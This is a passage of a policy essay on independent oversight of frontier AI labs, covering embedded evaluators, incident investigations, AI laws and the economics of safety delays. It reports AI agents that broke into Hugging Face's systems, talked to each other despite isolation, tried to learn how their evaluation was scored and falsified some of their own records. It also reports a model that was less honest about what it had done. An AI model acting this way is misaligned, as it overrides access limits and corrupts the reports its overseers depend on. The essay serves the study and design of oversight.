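- Can the reviewer test a model before the company adds safeguards? A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may score badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and the score then measures the refusals.
- Who can stop the work if the reviewer finds a serious problem?
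- What may the reviewer publish, and who can remove parts of it?

Reviewers can inform people outside the company only if they are allowed to publish their findings. To report much about training, they also need access to the training process, because testing only the finished product reveals little about how it was trained.

### Review inside a company

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has better access than most outsiders. Its members are well placed to ask colleagues for records and to have a model examined before it has safeguards. But they work for the company they review, and OpenAI's leadership can reject their advice. The company also decides what the public learns about these reviews.

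The directors on the board's Safety and Security Committee are further from the research teams, and OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But the committee depends on OpenAI's staff for much of its information, and a power to delay releases is of little use against a model the company uses only internally.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for safety cases require more people to agree before a training run. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, lists the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as the required approvers. He would add the board and some technical staff, because all three are senior managers.

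Internal review can still stop a valuable product. It stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI's testers also found to be less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. The public knows this because OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal. If the company had released the model anyway, outsiders might never have heard about the testers' concerns.

### Government institutes and commissioned evaluators

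Governments choose and fund the staff of the UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so neither institute depends on AI companies for appointments or pay. But both need a company's agreement to examine an unreleased model or test it without safeguards, and neither can order a company to stop a training run. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that industry insiders doubt whether CAISI has the expertise and money to examine the newest models properly.

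Companies themselves also commission evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. At the lowest level, evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is working at this level on the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. At the middle level, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may still require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them publicly.

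Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture is hard to reconcile with the requirement of financial independence. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Payment alone is less worrying, since companies also pay the accountants who audit them. The joint business is a stronger objection because a harsh report could cost Accenture more than the evaluation fee.

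### METR's investigation of the July incident

OpenAI allowed outsiders to investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked. On METR's usual terms, they took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

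The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, from 29 to 31 July. In their first report, they questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data, so the company invited them back for two days in early August. In their second report, they noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set during a third visit in mid-August. If the investigation had ended on schedule, it would have relied on evidence that the investigators later found to be incomplete.

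By the end, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Each investigator would have had to read about 72 of these records a day to finish them in the six days on site, and every record was extremely long. They gave most of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's comment that these agents' reports often missed key details, were wrong or were overconfident. Clymer and colleagues ask for a compelling reason to trust AI, and a lack of time does not provide one, though it makes the delegation understandable.

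The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored their work. Together they reached results none could have reached alone, so a safety test of a single agent would not have covered the danger. In about 7% of the records they checked, the investigators also found parts that agents had falsified. The changes were small, but an investigator who relied only on the agents' records could have missed them.

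OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry by Wijk and colleagues, which concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They could not investigate earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, how OpenAI had conducted its investigation, or the remedies it planned. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the fuller inquiry that METR wants, which would determine which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts. The August work was a good investigation of this narrower kind, but it does not show whether OpenAI's changes will prevent another such event.

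OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report to the company had more than 100. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit to worrying that their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and say that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

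A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. If companies did not offer this access voluntarily, the commenter wanted a law to require it for incidents above a set severity.

### Embedded evaluators since September

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the July incident, which arose long before any public release. Such tests also reveal little about whether a company's monitors cover all its models or how staff respond to an alert. Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden aims, wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It has a stake in this proposal because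 it has become one of those evaluators.

On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to this kind of access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms given to METR at Anthropic and to Apollo Research at OpenAI differ considerably:

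| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with company hardware and office space | Six people for four months |
| What they may see | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems; OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or commercial reasons |
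| Talking to staff | Part of the access Anthropic promised | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can ask for others |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo's access includes versions of models saved during training, which may not yet have all their safeguards. This is better than testing a finished product. Neither company has given its evaluators the power to stop a run, so their influence depends on what they can report.

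Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to Apollo's explanation quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. If Apollo finds no record of this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions, but not what the engineer said. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential. Without it, readers could take a missing finding to mean that there was no problem.

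The other assessments at OpenAI are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run, though Mother Jones reports that OpenAI admitted the scope is smaller than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

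Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She values those conversations because employees can point out what an outsider has overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. The published terms support him, since they require assessors to get approval before talking to employees, and few employees need approval to talk to each other.

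Anthropic's terms are closer to its pledge, but the lack of a veto doesn't guarantee an informative report. METR's November assessment of Anthropic omitted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. CNA reports that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. The same details about training can be both commercially valuable and essential for judging risk, so more goodwill on either side won't remove this conflict.

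### How release rules can miss internal use

A law that requires tests before a company releases a model has no effect on a model the company never releases. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research study, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) explain why a company might keep its best model to itself. AI researchers are among a laboratory's scarcest and most expensive staff, so a model that can do their work may be worth more inside the company than on sale. The lead it provides can also help the company build the next model sooner. Stix and colleagues expect that some advanced systems might only ever be used internally.

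Suppose the slow research agent from the opening example becomes good enough to run most of a laboratory's experiments. If the law applies only once customers get access, the agent could help train two successors before anyone outside has a right to ask about it, and each successor could do the same.

Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European laws and proposals to see whether they had this gap. In most, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. Regulators may therefore already have more authority than people assume. But a possible broad reading of "deploy" is weaker than a clear duty, because a company can dispute it in court while it keeps using the model.

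The study recommends that companies test models for scheming (covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend) before internal use as well as before release. It also recommends that they limit who can use each model and for what, and supervise internal deployment through a working team that monitors use and a board that oversees decisions. Selected government agencies would receive safety information before internal deployment begins. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer access to energy and better security in return.

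### What binding rules require

The laws in force or about to take effect differ in how far they reach inside a laboratory:

| | Internal use | Loss of control | Outside assessment | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties attach mainly to models on the EU market | One of the Code's main risk categories | The Code calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the market |
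| California's SB 53 | Developers must assess and report catastrophic risks from it | Part of the risks that developers must assess | No required audit | None; fines for breaking the law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | No required audit | None; fines for breaking the law |

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks, secure them and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Under one of the Act's recitals (introductory passages that guide its interpretation), the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's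 rights. Lawyers could dispute whether training a successor model counts as essential to a product when that product does not yet exist.

SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Anthropic has recently introduced new models so quickly that a quarterly summary may describe one it has already replaced.

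SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not be reportable on that ground. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, proposes a duty that would fit a break-in like the one at Hugging Face better. Developers would have to notify any organisation whose security their models get past without authorisation, if the models then gain material access to its protected systems or confidential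 information.

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. Lehane also lists Illinois's SB 315 among the measures OpenAI has supported, and wants states to adopt common safeguards that Congress could later turn into national law. He describes California's SB 813 as a process for designating qualified independent organisations to assess AI risks. A companion bill, AB 1405, would set standards for AI auditors, including rules on independence. Both bills had passed the legislature by 9 September and were headed to the governor. Designation would identify qualified assessors, but developers also need a reason to hire them.

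OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code. It counts a risk as severe if a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. This legal standard covers much smaller disasters than the company's own Preparedness Framework does. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. It has three tiers for loss of control. At the second, a model performs about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

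Most of these duties require a developer to write, test or report something. They don't let an official forbid a training run when the evidence for its safety is too weak. The Commission's power over the EU market comes closest, but it would not prevent a company from continuing to train a model in California. The American laws also don't require developers to report the figures on AI-run research that Sarma and colleagues found missing.

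State officials have turned to the courts to fill part of this gap. Mowshowitz reports that in September Florida's attorney general sought an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. Some commentators doubted that the case could survive a free-speech defence. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro, he described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can order a company to stop, but it usually hears the case after something has gone wrong, and judges have no agreed standard for deciding when training may resume.

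Australia announced a broader approach on 10 November, after a review of how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the government plans to require security controls at every stage of development, independent evaluation of models and rapid reporting of incidents. A new regulator would enforce these rules with "significant penalties". The security controls would cover models before release, where many of the other rules are weakest. The plan has no draft law, start date or definition of the companies it would cover, so nobody can yet tell whether the regulator could halt a run.

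### The White House accord and the planned standards body

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it commits them to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord covers more companies than the embedded assessments do, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. ITPro reports that OpenAI presented its November assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. The companies choose their auditors and negotiate the terms, so one signatory can satisfy the accord while giving its auditor far less access than another does.

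Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed that work on a standards body had begun, The Straits Times reported on 15 September in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies aim to launch the authority in late 2026 or early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of that report, the authority would set rules for reporting incidents, define how companies should meet their voluntary promises, support outside testing before release and certify auditors. Common rules could keep each company from defining "employee-like access" in its own way.

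The planners have not decided whether the authority would test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI. They don't expect to include Meta or most developers of open models at first. Some people in the industry fear that the authority could become a barrier to competitors who had no part in writing its standards. Beth Barnes, a possible scientific adviser, founded METR, so if appointed she would need to stay out of any decision about certifying it.

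Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. ETV Bharat reports that he wanted it to have US government backing. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and a federal agency supervises it. An authority founded by three AI companies would lack both these powers and federal supervision unless it acquired them later. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

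### Whether governments can write the rules now

Dean Ball doubts that officials can write sound technical standards for AI research yet. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in February 2026, he argues that nobody knows the best safeguards and that advanced AI will soon change both what is possible and what is desirable. An early standard could therefore make safety worse, for instance by committing developers to a method that no longer works. He prefers to leave technical details to the laboratories for now, but he does not want the public to take their word that they follow their own policies.

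Ball wants private experts to check whether AI companies keep their safety promises, much as private auditors check companies' published accounts against standards that a private body writes under a federal regulator's supervision. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no such check because legislators removed audit requirements from early drafts of both. Ball thinks this was probably for the best, since the drafts didn't specify who would qualify as an auditor or who would oversee the auditors. But it left no trusted body to settle the argument when a group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 within a day of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

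Ball's scheme could begin without a new law. An insurer might agree to cover some of a laboratory's liability only if the laboratory passed an outside check, which would give the reviewer some power over any laboratory that wanted to keep its insurance. Ball discloses a small stake in an AI insurance start-up. He says the scheme could fail if the checks became too expensive for new companies, if the industry captured the reviewers, or if the process turned into box-ticking.

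Lehane argues for mandatory rules, which he says can be limited to the few companies building the most capable systems and can change as the technology does. He thinks waiting too long is a bigger danger. He also objects that leading laboratories still largely set their own rules, and wants democratically accountable standards and independent verification instead. OpenAI now supports some bills it had not endorsed before, because of what he calls a recent jump in capabilities. As one of the companies under investigation, OpenAI has an interest in appearing cooperative and in helping to write the rules. Even so, its support for mandatory checks carries some weight because it would have to undergo them.

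The two positions are closer than they look, because both include independent verification under some federal oversight. Ball's doubts apply most strongly to detailed technical requirements, such as a law prescribing how to build an isolated environment. They apply much less to a duty to report incidents, preserve records and admit investigators, since officials can find out whether a safeguard failed without knowing which safeguard is best. A power to stop a training run falls between the two. Officials could use it safely only if they had decided in advance what evidence would justify a halt and what evidence would justify lifting it.

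## Whether the protection is worth the delay

A review delays whatever the model would have earned or done for people. It is worth the delay when the reduction in the probability of harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, exceeds the cost of waiting:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C,

where p₀ is the probability of a disaster without the review, p₁ is the probability with it, L is the loss the disaster would cause and C is the cost of waiting.

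In an invented example, a company has finished a model, and a review would delay its use by 11 days, as long as OpenAI's halt in September. Each day of delay costs $100 million, and the disaster that worries the reviewers would cost $1 trillion. The delay then costs $1.1 billion, or 0.11% of the possible loss, so the review breaks even if it lowers the probability of disaster by 0.11 percentage points, for example from 0.5% to 0.39%. If the probability was already below 0.11%, even a perfect review would cost more than it saved.

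### What changes the answer

The calculation counts everybody's losses, but a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose this company would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion of the $1 trillion. If its managers counted only the company's losses, they would want the review to lower the probability by 11 percentage points, 100 times as much as when everybody's losses count. They could calculate correctly and still skip a review that is clearly worthwhile for everyone else. Legal liability doesn't solve this problem, because a bankrupt company can't pay the rest, so there is a good case for giving outsiders a say in the decision.

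Some losses are also permanent. A company can start a delayed training run next month, but it can't recall copied weights. Waiting keeps both choices open, which has a value the formula leaves out. But delay can also do permanent harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Permanence is therefore a reason for caution only if the disaster would be much worse than what people lose by waiting.

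C should include the benefits that the delay postpones. If patients and other users would have gained $200 million a day from the model, waiting costs $300 million a day in total, and the break-even point triples to 0.33 percentage points. Users lose less if an older model already does most of the same work.

Postponed defence is harder to account for because it affects the probability of harm. Lehane cites a "defenders window" described by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. During this window, defenders can use the best models to strengthen important systems before attackers have anything as good. Suppose the review removes 0.15 points of risk from the model, but 11 more days of unrepaired flaws elsewhere add 0.05. The net reduction is then 0.10 points, slightly too little for the review to break even. A company could avoid much of this loss by letting a few defenders use the model under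 narrow conditions while the wider review continues.

### What waiting has to produce

Amodei thinks proposals to pause AI made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to improve alignment.

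In the invented example, suppose there is a 0.5% chance that the model has a fault that would cause the disaster. An 11-day test that catches 60% of such faults lowers the probability of disaster by 0.3 percentage points, which is worth $3 billion, nearly three times what the test costs. A test of the same length that catches 20% lowers it by 0.1 points and isn't quite worth the delay. Neither test is worth anything unless its result could change the company's decision to go ahead.

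If the model passes the better test, about a 0.2% chance of a fault remains. Provided that it didn't miss the same faults, a second test of the same length and quality would lower that chance by 0.12 percentage points, to about 0.08%, which is just enough to justify the delay. The remaining risk would be too small to justify another 11 days for a third test. Repeating one test soon stops being useful, so a long delay is worthwhile only if it produces new kinds of evidence.

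Anthropic's six-week training delay led to the repair of 18,000 security issues. That total doesn't measure how much safer the company became, because one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of trivial ones.

Critics of Anthropic's 14-day wait think it is too short to matter. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes what he calls the optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude would follow the take-off of recursive self-improvement before AI reached the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, far less than Amodei's year or two. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, the period Amodei recommends for legislation, would total 12 to 18 months. Even that overstates the slowdown, since older models could continue the research during each wait. The 14-day wait is better seen as a trial of the procedure than as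 a way to gain much time.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

Nobody has measured the probabilities in these examples for a real model. Suppose one adviser thinks a review would lower the probability of disaster by 1 percentage point, and another thinks 0.001 points. A manager who finds them equally credible should use the average, about 0.5 points, and wait. A manager who gives the first adviser only a 5% chance of being right gets a weighted average of about 0.05 points and should go ahead. The decision changes when that chance is about 11%, and no existing data can show whether the right value is higher or lower.

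A cautious person can argue that ignorance is a reason to wait, because the high estimate dominates the average unless there is good reason to dismiss it. A sceptic can reply that this would justify almost any delay, since anyone can imagine a large enough disaster, and that the same ignorance applies to the disasters a new model might prevent. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that automated research might only bring noticeably better models every month or two, or might lead to superintelligence within a few months to a couple of years. He considers this uncertainty the most important fact for policymakers but still opposes early technical standards. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 instead placed the burden of proof on developers.

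The two views are much easier to reconcile over a short delay that will produce specific evidence than over one with no end date and no planned test. The short delay does little harm if the sceptic is right, and the evidence may show that the cautious person is right.

### Why a company may not wait alone

A company that waits also has to think about its rivals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that companies A and B have each finished a model. Waiting for a review costs a company $1 billion. If only one waits, the other takes $2 billion of business from it. Each model that goes ahead without review brings both companies an expected loss of $2 billion, because a disaster would damage the whole industry. The table gives each company's result in billions of dollars:

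| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A −1, B −1 | A −5, B 0 |
| **A goes ahead** | A 0, B −5 | A −4, B −4 |

A does better by going ahead whatever B does. If B waits, A breaks even instead of losing $1 billion. If B goes ahead, A loses $4 billion instead of $5 billion. The same is true for B, so both go ahead and lose $4 billion each, although each would have lost only $1 billion if both had waited. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this problem by its standard name, the prisoner's dilemma.

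A fine of more than $1 billion for going ahead without review would make waiting the better choice whatever the other company did. Waiting would also be the better choice if a rival could take less than $1 billion of business. A company with a large lead may be in that position, which would help explain why Anthropic makes its willingness to pause depend on its lead. The table leaves out harm to everyone else, so the public has even more reason than the companies to want both to wait.

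Companies must decide whether to wait with every new model, so one might wait this time because its rival waited last time, but it would need to know what the rival had done. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports OpenAI's complaint that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its September pause hurt its competitive position.

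### The calls to pace development

"Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies, describes the same problem, an "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" that affects countries as well as companies (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Because the letter asks only for the tools to slow development, people who disagree about whether to slow down now can still sign it.

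Amodei's September essay goes further and calls for a slower pace now. His three steps address different parts of the table. Embedded evaluators would let companies verify that a rival was keeping its promises. Common limits among companies in democratic countries would keep careful companies from losing business, though he says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Agreements with authoritarian governments would extend the limits to rivals elsewhere. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), New York legislators asked the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, without waiting for governments, and to let third parties verify it.

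Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* compares further proposals that Amodei and OpenAI each published on 30 November. Amodei wants a law under which public agencies or licensed third parties could block training or deployment. OpenAI proposes standards that laboratories would agree among themselves, but does not specify who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke them. An agreement without a penalty does not change the numbers in the table, so Amodei's proposal is more likely to change what companies do.

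President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes his view that "whoever wins AI wins". This is a serious argument if the race is between the United States and China. If China would go ahead regardless, an American delay would give up part of the American lead and remove only the American share of the risk. Trump's refusal also makes a joint delay less likely, because China has less reason to wait if the United States has ruled it out. According to Alberto, China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies", so Amodei would have to convince both governments.

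In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the US has other ways to slow China down. Amodei favours one of them, export controls on chips, which might protect the lead during a delay but also make it harder to persuade China that pacing is a shared safety measure. Congress may disagree with the president after January, when Democrats take control of both chambers (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

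### Whether self-improvement should go ahead

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, opposes autonomous self-improvement altogether. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), he argues that research speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people, and calls the project "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". The case for a ban is strongest if reviewers will eventually be unable to understand what they are approving, because even a long review would then do very little to lower the probability of disaster.

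*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, proposes a broader prohibition that would halt dangerous advances while people keep using current, safe applications. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from the institute, warns that reaching enough confidence to resume might take decades of research. The benefits postponed over that time would be enormous, so the case for such a halt depends on a high probability of disaster or a loss that no sum of money can represent. Evidence that people could predict and verify the behaviour of several successive generations of more capable models would weaken that case.

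OpenAI's position in September was that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", and it wrote in a post on the subject that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" there. For now it agrees with Aguirre about full autonomy, but it disagrees about the earlier steps because it wants automated researchers, under human supervision, to improve alignment and defence as well as capabilities. This approach sacrifices fewer benefits than a ban would and lets the decision depend on the evidence.

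One weakness is that a company could approach full autonomy gradually without ever deciding to pursue it. Another is that somebody has to decide what counts as safe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce the safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The company has also proposed that the main test for its first capability threshold should be whether humans can still monitor its models. OpenAI would have a reason to allow more autonomy if outside tests found that monitoring remained reliable as models improved, and a reason to allow less if monitoring kept failing after attempts to fix it.

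Amodei would continue development with staged controls. In his November essay, he gives three reasons for rejecting a general pause: authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. Staged controls also let people learn how safeguards fail by testing them on real models, while limiting the damage at each stage. But the case for them depends on reviewers being able to refuse a request. If reviewers miss a series of serious failures, supporters of staged controls should move towards a halt. Thezvi objects that Amodei has promised to stop if safe development proves impossible but doesn't explain how the company would find out.

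Others see no need for special restrictions while the evidence of runaway growth is weak. Computer scientist John Thickstun told the Associated Press that experiments in using models to train better models had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. The best calibration of the feedback loop also suggests that it is not yet self-sustaining. On this view, the drawbacks of restrictions are certain but the benefits are speculative, and early rules may commit developers to the wrong safeguards. Ordinary security rules and liability would still apply. Evidence that should change this view includes a sustained acceleration at several companies, measured by outsiders and caused mainly by AI.

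Much of that evidence would first appear inside the companies, where sceptics can't see it. Anyone who makes restrictions depend on evidence therefore has good reason to support compulsory disclosure, which Pachocki also wants. Isolation and monitoring can be worth the delay even if the sceptics are right about runaway growth, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so without any self-sustaining acceleration.

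### When a review makes people less careful

An approval can create more confidence than the evidence supports. Thezvi worries that companies could satisfy a legal duty to assess risks by writing reports only to comply. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework for complying with SB 53 and another for its own decisions. He also doubts that testing and auditing will change much unless a bad result has consequences.

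The danger is greatest when people take more risk because a model has passed review. In the earlier example, the model had a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster. If approval leads the company to give it twice as much access, and this doubles the chance to 1%, a review that catches 60% of faults reduces the chance to 0.4%, which is still below the original 0.5%. A review that catches 20% reduces it only to 0.8%, so the company would have been safer with no review and the original access.

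A company can test its reviewers by planting faults and counting how many they find, though planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones. It can then limit what their approval allows, with a small increase in access after a weak test and larger increases only after stronger ones. This doesn't stop a company from pressing reviewers for a favourable answer, so they also need protection if they refuse.

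### Whether costly controls favour large companies

Review can also strengthen the companies that can best afford it. If a full review programme costs $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue spends 0.1% of that revenue on review, while a company with $100 million spends half. If large companies also write the standards, they may choose methods that suit their own equipment.

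A common answer, which Lehane supports, is to apply the strictest rules only to the largest developers. That protects most small companies, but not a newcomer that has almost caught up with the leaders. Public test facilities and shared monitoring tools would lower the newcomer's costs without lowering the standard. Costs may also fall as reviewers gain experience. Ball estimates that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.10% of revenue on average, although accountants have had centuries to develop their methods.

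Weak controls can also concentrate power. If self-improvement works as well as its supporters hope, the first company to automate its research could gain a lead that no rival could close. The Free Press Journal reports that Altman has named two ways AI could go very badly, loss of human control and the concentration of power in one person or company. The risk of favouring incumbents is therefore a stronger argument against letting them write and enforce the rules than against having rules. An authority with public oversight and members from smaller companies would address more of the objection than an exemption from review would.
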